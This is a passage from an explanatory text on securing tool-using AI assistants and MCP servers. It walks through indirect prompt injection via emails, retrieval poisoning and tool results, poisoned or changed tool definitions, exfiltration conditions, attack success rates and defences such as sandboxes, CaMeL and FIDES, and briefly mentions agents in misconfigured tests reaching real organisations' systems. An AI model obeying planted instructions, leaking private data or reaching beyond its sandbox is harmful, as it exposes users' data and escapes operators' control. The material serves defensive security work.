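Many open-source servers run on the user's own computer, where the OAuth steps don't apply, so the low OAuth figure for these servers doesn't show that their developers ignored the standard. The gap between the two internet surveys may come partly from how the servers were chosen, since an open server's tools are easier to test than those of a server behind a sign-in.

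Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one let anyone who connected query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses in a company's customer database. Padilla found 687 tools that could run shell commands without access controls. He also found that 41.6% of the servers in one scan had disappeared three days later, which suggests many were short-lived experiments.

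OAuth didn't guarantee secure sign-in. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. About 97% had flaws in dynamic registration, such as letting an anonymous caller register any return address. The 97% figure can't be generalized to all OAuth servers, because the researchers tested only those that offered dynamic registration and had to leave out 316 with strict company access controls. It still supports the decision to deprecate dynamic registration.

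Fixed keys are also a risk because people leave them in files. A survey cited in *Agent Authenticator* found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub pages, of which 2,117 still worked. *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol* (2025) describes published servers whose code contained working keys for paid language models, which strangers could use at the owner's expense. *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (2026) analysed 10,655 servers and also found leaked keys, tokens and unencrypted login details.

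### The confused deputy

On her company's expenses website, Maya can see only her own claims. Her employer connects the assistant to the expenses system with a single key that gives access to everyone's claims. Maya asks, "What did we spend on taxis in September?" The assistant sends the company's key, the expenses system accepts it, and the answer includes her colleague Daniel's taxi to a hospital.

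Nobody broke in and Maya didn't mean to pry, but the assistant acted as a *confused deputy*, a program that uses its wide authority for someone who lacks it. The expenses system can't prevent this by checking the key, because the key is valid for all claims and the request contains no reliable information about who asked.

Anthropic warns companies that a shared connector key gives every employee the key's access. If each employee signs in individually, Claude can reach only what that employee may see. Anthropic advises limiting a shared key to data that all members should have. A key limited this way would be no use for expenses, since Maya and Daniel may each see only their own claims.

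The employer could keep the shared key and have the application add Maya's identity from her login, as the shop did for refunds. The expenses server must then return only her claims.

The same confusion can arise during sign-in. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes an attack on MCP servers that connect all their users to another company's service under one identity. After Maya approves such a server once, the other company's website records her consent. An attacker then registers a program with the server and sends Maya a link. When she opens it, the website skips the consent page because the request carries the server's identity, and the attacker's program gains access to her account. The server must therefore ask Maya to approve each new program before sending her to the other company's website.

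An MCP server also must not pass a token it received from a client to another service. It has to obtain a separate token for that service, so that the service's checks still work and its logs record which program made the request.

### What a valid token leaves open

Maya now asks her assistant to close FAC-212, the issue about a projector fault, but the model writes FAC-221, which is about a leaking pipe. Both calls would carry the same token with the same scope, and Maya is allowed to close either issue, so the wrong call passes every check the tracker makes.

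The token shows that this client may use this tool for Maya. She gave that permission on the consent page, perhaps weeks earlier, before either fault existed. The tracker never received her message to the assistant, so it can't compare the message with the call. Only the application has both, so the application or Maya has to catch the mistake.

A stricter design could have Maya's device sign the exact arguments of a call when she approves it. The tracker could then verify that she had approved closing FAC-221, not just that she had once connected an assistant. This would stop calls she never saw, but not calls she approved without reading.

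A server can limit the damage from an unwanted call even if it can't recognise the call as unwanted. Model Context Protocol's guidance is to start with scopes for low-risk reading and request others when an operation needs them. The guidance is also to avoid scopes such as "full-access", because anyone who steals a token with that scope can use it for unrelated operations. Narrow scopes lead to more consent pages, and users may stop reading these if they see too many, as they do with approval requests. Short expiry times limit the damage from a stolen token without interrupting the user. A thief can use a one-hour token for at most an hour, unless he also has the longer-lived refresh token that renews it.

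### Rules for tools, arguments and spending

An application can further limit what a token can be used for by listing the permitted tools. This matters most when nobody approves the tool calls. Claude's Research feature, for example, can use connected tools without further approval, and Anthropic tells users to disable those that can write data.

In ChatGPT, a company's administrators can decide which groups of employees may use an app and which of its actions are available. When the app's author adds new actions, administrators can have ChatGPT enable all of them, only the read actions, or none until an administrator has reviewed them.

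Administrators can also restrict arguments. Maya's employer could let the assistant send email only to addresses that match this pattern:

```text
^[^@]+@example\.com$
```

The address must be some text without an @, followed by "@example.com" and nothing else. Without the final dollar sign, which marks the end of the address, the rule would also accept "daniel@example.com.attacker.net". OpenAI gives the model these rules in advance so that it can explain a refusal, but the software enforces them regardless of what the model does. A correct pattern keeps messages inside the company, but it doesn't prevent a salary list from going to the wrong colleague.

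A spending limit has to add up payments, as the shop's code did with the refunds on one order. For a monthly budget, the rule is:

allow the payment if spent this month + amount ≤ budget

Software that enforces a spending limit must check and update the total spent in one step. Otherwise, with €100 left, two simultaneous payments of €80 could both pass. Assistants that spend from the same budget must also share one counter, because two with separate €500 limits can spend €1,000. A limit at the bank or payment company is safest, since it still holds if the application's code is wrong.

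These controls may cover only one product. OpenAI says ChatGPT's rules for custom MCP connections don't directly apply to Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. Codex has its own managed settings for approvals, sandboxing and permitted MCP servers, so an administrator who blocks a server in ChatGPT may have to block it again in Codex.

### Gateways and logs

A gateway between applications and servers can block tools by name. It can also apply the same rules for tool arguments across several products, but to check most arguments it has to read the message itself.

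The gateway also has to be on the route the calls take. When Maya uses a custom connector in Claude, even in the desktop app, Claude connects to the server from Anthropic's cloud, not her computer. A gateway that only inspects traffic leaving the office would miss those calls, so her employer would have to place one in front of the server.

Logs help people find out what happened and revoke the right credential. *Introducing MCP 7-28 for AI Application Developers* (Park, 2026) recommends linking the model calls, searches, tool calls and outside requests behind each user request in a single trace. For Maya's pipe, that trace could show whether she typed the wrong number or whether the model or the application changed it. It should also include who approved the call and which client sent it. The log shouldn't contain the tokens themselves, because anyone who can read it could then use them.

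### Sandboxes

A programmer at Maya's company uses an assistant with two tools, one that reads issues and one that runs shell commands. The assistant can also delete issues without a dedicated tool, because a shell command can read the issue tracker's key from a configuration file and send a deletion request over the internet. That request doesn't pass through the MCP gateway. With an unrestricted shell, the assistant can reach nearly everything the programmer's account can.

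Lists of permitted commands don't limit an agent well. *Agent Sandboxing*, from the programming-assistant maker Cursor, reports that even seemingly harmless commands such as "find" gave the agent more power than users intended. "Find" searches for files, but some options let it delete them or start other programs. Cursor built a *sandbox*, where the operating system limits what a program can do, instead of a much more detailed list. According to Cursor, a sandboxed command can work in the project but can't freely read protected files, write outside approved folders or contact arbitrary internet addresses.

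File and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that without network limits, an agent under an attacker's influence could send out private keys, and without file limits, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access. NVIDIA recommends requiring approval for network connections or allowing only a short list of destinations, along with company-wide blocks that individual users can't override.

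What a sandbox covers matters as much as how strong it is. Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, but according to Anthropic, the program's file tools and MCP servers still run directly on the computer. Running the whole program in a container or virtual machine restricts those too. Even then, data that the agent can read can leak through any permitted network connection, and an agent that is allowed to edit the project can damage its code.

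Local MCP servers are a particular concern because they normally run with the same privileges as the application that starts them. The Model Context Protocol requires applications with one-click installation to show the full start command and get the user's consent. It also recommends running the server in a sandbox, which protects users who can't tell whether the command is safe.

Credentials can also stay outside the sandbox. Docker, a maker of container software, describes a setup for Cursor's agent in which a program on the host handles the sign-in to Cursor, so the sandbox doesn't store the credentials. A similar setup for the tracker would stop the agent from copying the key, but the agent could still misuse the tracker through the host program unless that program checked each request.

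Docker's sandbox runs Cursor without approval prompts by default. Other products keep the prompts but show them less often. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. Cursor reports that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, and that most of the remaining requests are for internet access. The two companies measured different things in their own products, and neither figure measures how much harm the sandbox prevented. But people read approval requests more carefully when there are fewer of them, so the reduction probably improves safety as well as convenience.

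A sandbox works only if it is configured the way its owner thinks it is. In 2026, AI companies disclosed that agents in misconfigured tests had reached real organisations' systems. Developers should therefore check a sandbox before they let an agent work in it unattended, by trying to read a forbidden file and contact a forbidden address from inside it.

Isolation helps least with operations that are meant to change something outside the sandbox. An assistant that pays invoices needs access to the bank, and a sandbox that allows this access will also allow a payment to the wrong supplier.

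## Instructions hidden in documents, tool results and tool definitions

Maya asks her assistant to summarise an email from a supplier. Someone has broken into the supplier's account and added an instruction for the assistant to forward her recent invoices to an outside address. Maya has let the assistant read invoices and send email, so its credentials cover both operations. The invoices will be sent if the model writes a tool call to forward them and nothing blocks that call.

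NIST calls this agent hijacking, or indirect prompt injection. It's "indirect" because the attacker reaches the assistant only through text that it reads while working for someone else.

### One sequence of text

A model calculates each token of its output from everything in its context:

p(next token | standing instructions, tool definitions, Maya's request, the email)

The application or the provider joins these parts into a single sequence. Markers show where each part begins, but they are tokens too, and affect the output only as far as the model learned to use them in training. The email has to influence the output for the model to summarise it, and nothing in the calculation keeps it from also influencing the next tool call.

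Databases once had a similar weakness. If a website pasted a customer's name into a database command, a customer could type a command in the name field and the database would run it. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the values separately, so that the database never interprets a value as a command. Language models have no separate channel for data. Whether text counts as data or an instruction also depends on the task. If Maya says "do what Daniel's email asks", the requests in that email become legitimate instructions.

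Training models to rank instructions by their source makes them less likely to obey planted text, but it doesn't guarantee that they will ignore it.

### Planted passages in a collection

A retrieval pipeline puts passages into the context because they resemble the question. Neither cosine similarity nor BM25 depends on who wrote them. An attacker therefore needs a way to add text to the collection, and the text has to rank highly for a question somebody will ask. For example, if a shop indexes its customer reviews, any customer can add text.

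In the classic measurement, *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), the researchers added five passages for each targeted question to a collection of millions of texts, and the model then gave the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time. The models are now old, and the researchers knew the questions in advance, so the figure isn't a good estimate for a current system. The small number of passages still matters, because if a pipeline passes only five or ten passages to the model, planted ones can make up most of them, however large the collection is.

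Injection depends on who may write a document, but the careful lists companies keep usually cover who may read it. Maya's employer could leave customer tickets and incoming email out of the collection, or keep them in a separate collection that it never searches on behalf of an assistant with payment tools.

If the assistant also has tools, a planted passage can lead it to change data, as with the fake policy update in the shop's reviews. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of MCP's risks, uses the term "cross-primitive escalation" for cases where material that a server offers only for reading leads the model to call a tool that writes.

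### Text inside tool results

Function calling opens a second channel for hidden instructions, because the application adds each tool result to the context before the model decides what to do next. The result might be a web page, an issue in the tracker or a calendar invitation, and a stranger may have written it. When the provider runs the tool, the application usually can't check the result before the model reads it.

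Much of the evidence comes from competitions run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses. In a spring 2025 competition held with the UK AI Security Institute, participants made 1.8 million attempts to get agents to misbehave, across 22 models. About 62,000 attempts, or 3.4%, succeeded (Gray Swan, 2025).

A later competition (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) focused on instructions in outside content, and attackers had to hijack the agent without the user noticing. In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), Gray Swan reports that 464 people made over 272,000 attacks on 13 models and succeeded against every model. Concealment makes the problem worse for someone like Maya, who would get an ordinary summary of the supplier's email and have no reason to check her sent messages.

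Between 15% and 50% of attacks that work on one model also work on another, according to Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security*. Keeping a model's details secret therefore protects it only partially.

### Misleading tool definitions

With MCP, tool definitions are a third channel for hidden instructions, because the server's author writes them and the application copies them into the context. A misleading definition (*tool poisoning*) can affect the model before it calls any tool, even if it never calls the poisoned one. For example, text in a weather server's definition could change how the model uses Maya's email tool, because both definitions are in the same context. Plain function calling doesn't have this channel unless the developer uses definitions from an outside source.

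Training a model to distrust tool results may do little against instructions hidden in tool definitions. OpenAI's software puts function definitions into the system message, next to the developer's instructions, so a definition written by an outsider can end up in the part of the context the model is trained to trust most.

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, tested seven applications with poisoned tools. Six used the same model, yet the outcomes differed, so much of the protection must come from the application. Five of the seven didn't check tool definitions before passing them to the model. Some showed every argument in an approval box before a call, but the user had to scroll sideways to see them all, so stolen data could be out of view.

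Huang and colleagues also cite an earlier benchmark, *MCPTox*, which ran 1,312 malicious cases on 20 agents, using 353 real tools from 45 servers. The attacks worked on o1-mini 72.8% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at less than 3%. Providers have since replaced both models.

Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *MCPSECBENCH*, used somewhat newer software and ran each attack 15 times on three applications:

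| Share of runs in which the attack succeeded | Claude Desktop (Opus 4.5) | OpenAI (GPT-4.1) | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading definition | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Definition changed later | 93% | 73% | 93% |
| Instructions in outside content | 33% | 0% | 27% |

The last row is weak evidence of resistance because, of its 45 runs, 34 ended in technical errors, nine in successful attacks and only two in refusals. All of OpenAI's runs in that row were errors, so its 0% success rate is no evidence of resistance. The results for misleading definitions are clearer, because the attack succeeded every time.

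Most servers are not malicious. In a survey of 1,899 open-source servers that Huang and colleagues cite, 5.5% showed signs of tool poisoning. But someone who connected ten servers picked at random from such a group would have a 43% chance (1 − 0.945¹⁰) of including at least one with those signs. People don't choose servers at random, and the risk should be much lower with a provider's reviewed directory.

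### Definitions that change after approval

Authors can revise their tools at any time, so a server that was harmless when Maya connected it can later send her assistant a misleading definition. The author may have planned this from the start or sold the server to someone else. Security researchers call this a *rug pull*. It worked in most of the runs in the table above.

*Pinning* is the simplest reply. When Maya accepts a tool, the application stores a fingerprint of its definition:

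fingerprint = SHA-256(name + description + argument schema)

The application computes it again after every refresh and withholds the tool if the two differ. Copying the server's tool list into each request, as Anthropic's connector now allows, has much the same effect. But pinning doesn't distinguish a harmful change from a corrected spelling mistake, so someone has to review every revision. If revisions are frequent, people will probably start accepting them unread.

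*Signing* lets an application confirm who published a definition and that nobody has altered it since. The author signs the definition with a private key, and the application checks the signature with the matching public key. Gaire and colleagues describe one such proposal, the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, and compare MCP to browser extensions and software package registries, which tightened signing and publisher checks after people abused their openness. A signature protects Maya from an impostor, but not from a dishonest author who signs a poisoned definition.

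Only review checks what the definition contains. A person or a program can do it. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from the Chinese company Tencent that uses a language model to audit a server's code and definitions, and can also test a running server. The auditing model is open to the same attack because it has to read text that an attacker may have written. The developers therefore had to design it to treat everything it examines as untrusted.

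These measures apply only to the definition. Even after Maya's employer has reviewed, signed and pinned a server's definition, the server can still return planted instructions in a result or start running different code.

### What an attacker needs to steal data

A planted instruction can make an assistant leak private data only under three conditions, which the software developer Simon Willison called the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. The assistant must have access to private data, read text that an attacker can influence, and have some way to send data out. Removing any one of these prevents this kind of theft, even if the model would follow a planted instruction.

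The third condition is the easiest to overlook, since loading a web address or commenting on a public issue is enough.

Maya's employer might approve two servers separately:

| | Private data | Text from outsiders | Way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company files, read only | Yes | No | No |
| Web page reader | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both in one assistant | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The file server contains only documents that staff have written, and it can't contact anyone. The page reader has nothing confidential to disclose. Reviewing each server separately would therefore find no problem. The risk appears when Maya connects both, even if neither is malicious or faulty, and she may be the only person who knows that she has. Ten servers make 45 possible pairs, so reviewing every combination soon becomes impractical. An application can instead record which of the three properties each tool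 has and warn her when a new connection brings all three together.

A single server can also meet all three conditions. Email is one example, since an inbox holds private messages, strangers can write to it, and the same account sends mail. Gaire and colleagues reconstruct another case, involving the database company Supabase. An outsider could submit a support ticket that led a developer's assistant with wide database access to copy private records into the ticket, where the outsider could read them.

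The condition applies only to theft. To cause an unwanted refund or delete a project, an attacker needs just the untrusted text and a tool that makes the change. Cutting the shop's refund assistant off from the internet wouldn't stop a planted review from influencing it.

### How often attacks succeed

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) introduced a standard way to measure such attacks. It gives an agent 97 tasks in simulated email, banking, travel and messaging software. In 629 test cases, it also plants an attacker's instructions in the tool results. Software then checks whether the agent did its own task and whether it did the attacker's.

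Test results depend heavily on the attack used. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on AgentDojo. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and one the testers developed specially succeeded 81%. A low attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks may therefore only mean that the list is out of date.

This helps explain two claims from July 2026 that seem to conflict. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) states that the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so the tests could no longer show improvement. Anthropic published results from a harder Gray Swan benchmark, on which attackers succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time. The security specialist Bruce Schneier reproduced those results in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The table combines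 them with figures for older Claude models from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and from VentureBeat.

| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% (10), 63% (100) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% (200) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 0.5% | 5.5% (15) |
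| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 0.2% | 2.0% (15) |
| Muse Spark | Gray Swan, indirect injection | – | 16.5% (15) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, indirect injection | – | 20.0% (15) |

Attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% (1 − 0.953¹⁰) within ten attempts and 99% within 100. The difference suggests that vulnerability varies by situation, with attacks succeeding quickly in some and every attempt failing in others. The average success rate can therefore be low even if the assistant is easy to hijack on a particular task.

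The success rate of attacks also depends on the kind of work the model is doing. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted programming environment, but most attacks eventually succeeded when it operated a computer through its screen. For Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports that an attacker who adapted to the model succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts at programming tasks, and that the rate in a web browser was 31% before safeguards. For Opus 5, the rate was 0% across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. That is a large improvement, but even if those scenarios were a random sample of real browsing, no successes in 129 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%.

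Most of these numbers come from a developer describing its own product. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, publishes results for many developers' models and keeps the test items private so nobody can train on them. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did far worse. Attacks succeeded 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A company that hosts its own model to keep data in-house may therefore take on a much larger injection risk. The tracker uses version 2.0 of the benchmark,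 so its figures may not be comparable with those in the table.

*ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Simon Segal, 2026) reports less encouraging results. It tested eight leading models on 147 attack scenarios set in ordinary office work, and every model failed most of them. Cohen and Simon Segal work for Alice, which sells AI security services and so benefits from alarming results, much as a model provider benefits from reassuring ones. But the scenarios also differ from Gray Swan's. They cover seven areas of work in seven industries, and a benchmark built around business workflows could easily find weaknesses that a more general one misses.

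Even at the best rates, attacks can do harm at scale. If 10,000 assistants read the same web page with planted instructions and 0.2% of them obey, the attacker has hijacked 20 without needing to know in advance which ones.

### Filters

A filter is a separate program, often a small model, that checks text before the main model reads it or calls before they run. It can remove many known attacks with little computation, but when attacks are rare, most of its alarms can be false. Suppose one tool result in 10,000 contains a planted instruction, and a filter catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of harmless results. In 10,000 results it will raise about 100 false alarms and, usually, one real one. If the application blocks everything flagged, Maya loses 1% of her ordinary emails and web pages. If it asks her about each one, she will learn to approve them without checking.

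VentureBeat's figures show that the safeguards Anthropic runs alongside the model make attacks less likely to succeed but don't stop them all. On programming tasks with Opus 4.8, the safeguards cut the attack success rate per attempt from 7.03% to 2.09%. When Opus 4.6 was operating a computer, they cut an attacker's chance of succeeding within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

In *MCPSECBENCH*, two published defences for agents prevented on average 18% and 29% of the attacks they covered. In Claude Desktop, both stopped every attack that used a changed tool definition, but in Cursor the same attack succeeded in 100% of runs with one defence and 67% with the other. A filter's performance in one application is evidently a poor guide to its performance in another. MCIP, the defence with the wider coverage, prevented only two of 45 attacks that used misleading definitions, and it nearly doubled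 the cost of running Claude Desktop.

### Training against attackers who adapt

The other main defence is to train the model to resist these instructions. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI created examples in which text from a less trusted source conflicted with the developer's instructions, and trained a model to ignore the conflicting text. The model became more resistant to attacks, including kinds left out of the training data. But a model shouldn't learn to ignore every outside instruction, because then it couldn't help when Maya asks it to work through a checklist that Daniel has sent her.

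OpenAI describes the limited number of training examples people can write as a bottleneck, so it trained a model called GPT-Red to find successful attacks. The training used self-play, in which attacking and defending models improve against each other. OpenAI uses GPT-Red's findings to make its released models more robust. This should help most against attacks similar to those GPT-Red discovers, but human attackers may think of different ones.

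Researchers often miss this when they test a new defence, because they tend to use old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences, including filters and special training, with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defences had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks, but the adapted attacks succeeded against most of them more than 90% of the time.

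Training has clearly improved since then, and an attacker now needs many more attempts against the best models. But OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and none of the later results guarantees protection. A developer whose assistant reads strangers' text should expect some attacks to succeed, and use code to prevent a hijacked model from having access to both private data and a way to send it out in the same task.

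## Designs that limit what untrusted text can change

Even the best-trained models obey some planted instructions. A developer can limit what those instructions achieve by letting only trusted input decide which operations run. Untrusted text can then supply only values, such as a date or a summary.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs of this kind. Each requires that untrusted text, once a model has read it, cannot trigger any action with harmful consequences. The researchers doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so each design deliberately limits the tasks an agent can do.

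### Menus and plans

The simplest design is a fixed menu. A shop's assistant might send a customer a link to her last order, or open her password or payment settings. The model matches her message to one entry, and the result goes to her without passing through the model. Instructions planted in a product review have no effect because the model never reads the review. For the same reason, the assistant can't answer a question about what the order contains.

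An assistant that plans before it reads can do more. Suppose Maya writes, "Email today's schedule to my manager." Before opening her calendar, the model lists two calls, one to read today's events and one to email her manager. The application then allows only those calls. Text planted in a meeting invitation can't add a third call or change the recipient, but it can change what the email says, for example by adding a false claim that Maya is ill.

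Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, estimated how often a plan can stop an attack. They sorted 144 combinations of task and attack from the banking part of AgentDojo, the benchmark that plants instructions in tool results. In 97 combinations, the attack needed calls or file reads that a plan for the user's task wouldn't contain. In the other 47, the plan could already contain everything the attack needed.

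### One model plans and another reads

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting the work between two models. The *planner* receives the user's request and can call tools, but untrusted text goes only to the *reader*, which has no tools. When the reader summarises an email, ordinary software stores the summary under a name such as $email-summary-1. The planner can then write "display $email-summary-1" without receiving the summary itself.

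The developer can also restrict the reader's answers. If Maya wants this month's invoices sent to the accounts department, a separate reader can check each file and answer only yes or no to whether it is one of them. Malicious text in a file can then cause that file to be sent as an invoice, but no others.

The split doesn't protect the values that the reader returns. Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) pointed this out in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, which introduced CaMeL. Willison (2025) accepts the criticism and explains their solution in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. In CaMeL, the planner writes its plan as a program in a restricted version of Python, and a special interpreter runs it while tracking where each value came from.

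Suppose Maya types, "Send Bob the document he asked for in our last meeting." Bob is a client who isn't in her contacts, but the meeting notes contain his address. A simplified program might look like this:

```python
notes = find_latest_notes("Bob")
title = ask_reader(notes, "Which document did Bob ask for?")
address = ask_reader(notes, "What is Bob's email address?")
document = fetch_document(title)
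send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

The planner writes all five lines before anything opens the notes. As the interpreter runs them, it attaches two tags to each value, one for where the value came from and one for who may read it. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which describes a successor to CaMeL, calls these tags *sources* and *readers*.

| Value | Sources | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| notes | Meeting notes | Maya, Bob |
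| title | Meeting notes | Maya, Bob |
| address | Meeting notes | Maya, Bob |
| document | Company drive, selected by a title from the notes | Maya, Daniel, Bob |

Now suppose an attacker adds a line to the notes that makes the reader return "bob@attacker.example". The program still runs the same five lines in the same order. A fixed plan would therefore send the document to the attacker, even though the planner never saw the added line.

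CaMeL prevents this by checking a policy before each call. A policy for send_email could be:

```python
def check_send_email(to, attachment):
    if not to.sources <= {"Maya", "Maya's contacts"}:
        return "ask Maya"
    if to.value not in attachment.readers:
        return "ask Maya"
    return "allow"
```

The first test passes only if the address came entirely from Maya or her contacts. The false address came from the notes, so the interpreter stops and asks her. This works however convincing the planted line was, because the test doesn't depend on a model's judgement. But Bob's real address would also have come from the notes, so the policy would stop an email to him too. If Bob were in her contacts, the program could look him up there and send the email without asking her.

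The second test covers the document. If the attacker substitutes the title of a salary list, the interpreter detects that Bob isn't allowed to read the file and prompts Maya. If the attacker picks another document that Bob is allowed to read, and Bob's address comes from Maya's contacts, the email goes out with the wrong attachment.

### Labels that follow the data

CaMeL's tags are a form of *information-flow control*, a much older security technique in which data carries labels that limit where it may go. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply it in a Microsoft system called FIDES. Each piece of data is either trusted or untrusted, and has a set of people who may read it. When the system combines two pieces, a and b, the result gets the stricter label:

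trusted(a + b) = trusted(a) and trusted(b)

readers(a + b) = readers(a) ∩ readers(b)

If Maya and Daniel may read one file, and Daniel and Bob may read another, only Daniel may read a summary of both. Before a tool call that changes something, FIDES can require that only trusted data influenced the choice of call. Before a call that sends data out, it can require that every recipient is allowed to read that data.

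FIDES plans one step at a time, whereas CaMeL writes a whole program first. When a tool returns an email, the planner sees the trusted parts, with variable names in place of the rest. The planner can pass a variable to another tool, ask a separate reader to process it, or open it. Opening an untrusted variable makes the whole conversation untrusted, so later calls to sensitive tools fail.

Some requests depend on what an email contains, such as "If one of my new emails asks for a meeting, add it to my calendar." The planner can request a yes-or-no answer from the reader and open only that answer. A choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit and a choice among eight options at most three. That is too little to hold a written instruction, so a developer may decide to let such answers influence a call. An attacker can still cause a false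 yes and supply the wrong time for the meeting. Costa and colleagues left these restricted answers out of their benchmark tests because most of the tasks didn't need them.

Labels can miss information that leaks through the choice of operations. Suppose a program sends an email only if Maya's bank balance is above €10,000. Even if the email is empty, the recipient can infer something about the balance. FIDES deliberately doesn't track such leaks, because stopping them would block too many ordinary tasks. CaMeL tracks them, but Garby and colleagues found cases it misses. Their own system runs agents in a small programming language, and they verified its guarantees with proof-checking software.

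### A rule for whole sessions

Tracking every value takes a lot of software. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a coarser rule that developers can apply when they choose an assistant's tools. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties unless a person or another reliable check supervises it:

- it processes untrusted input;
- it has access to private data or sensitive systems;
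- it can change things or communicate with the outside.

The rule builds on Willison's "lethal trifecta", but its third property also covers changes, so it applies to unwanted payments as well as theft. Meta gives an example of each permitted pair:

| Agent | What it keeps | What the developer restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | Web pages and the user's private details | A person confirms bookings and payments, and the agent can't visit addresses it has made up |
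| Web researcher | Web pages and free use of the internet | The browser has no saved logins and little private data |
| Internal programmer | Company systems and the power to change them | Software filters what the agent reads by author |

An agent can also switch pairs during a session. For example, it could research on the open web, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens company files. Planted text from the web might still mislead it, but it could no longer send the files anywhere.

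Meta published no attack tests with the rule and warns that an agent can satisfy it and still make mistakes or have excessive permissions. The rule also can't distinguish Bob's address in Maya's contacts from one in the meeting notes, because it classifies the session rather than individual values.

### Security, completed tasks and cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They compared it with two versions of an ordinary agent, one undefended and one with labels and policies added. The middle four columns show the percentage of tasks completed without an attack, and the last column shows successful attacks after the researchers removed misjudged cases.

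| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 0 |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 0 |

The policies stopped every attack in both kinds of agent, so the benefit of FIDES is that it finishes more tasks under them. Costa and colleagues report that it completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent, but their comparison is with the basic agent that has policies. Averaged over the four areas, the undefended agent completed 84% of tasks and FIDES completed 50%. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the basic agent with policies grew to 16%.

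The perfect security score was also partly due to the test set-up. The researchers labelled a field as untrusted if AgentDojo plants an attack in it somewhere. Developers of real products don't have a list of the fields attackers will use, and a single field wrongly labelled as trusted could let an attack through.

For CaMeL, Garby and colleagues ran the banking tasks again with GPT-5.2, alongside their own agent, RANDORI:

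| System | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks in finished runs |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| RANDORI, policies on | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |

The evaluation didn't include an ordinary undefended agent, so the table shows the effect of CaMeL's policies but not of its split between planner and reader. With the policies off, only one attack on CaMeL succeeded. The task was to read a file and follow its instructions exactly, so the planner wrote a program that would call whichever tool the file named. This let the file's author choose the operation, which the design was meant to prevent.

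RANDORI's planner can *endorse* data by declaring in advance that a sensitive call may use a particular untrusted value. For example, if Maya asks it to pay the bill in a file, the program can endorse the payment details in that file. Both successful attacks on RANDORI replaced the contents of such a file with a false bill. Labels can't distinguish the false bill from the real one because both would come from the same place. Without endorsement, the agent blocks the attack but also can't pay the real bill.

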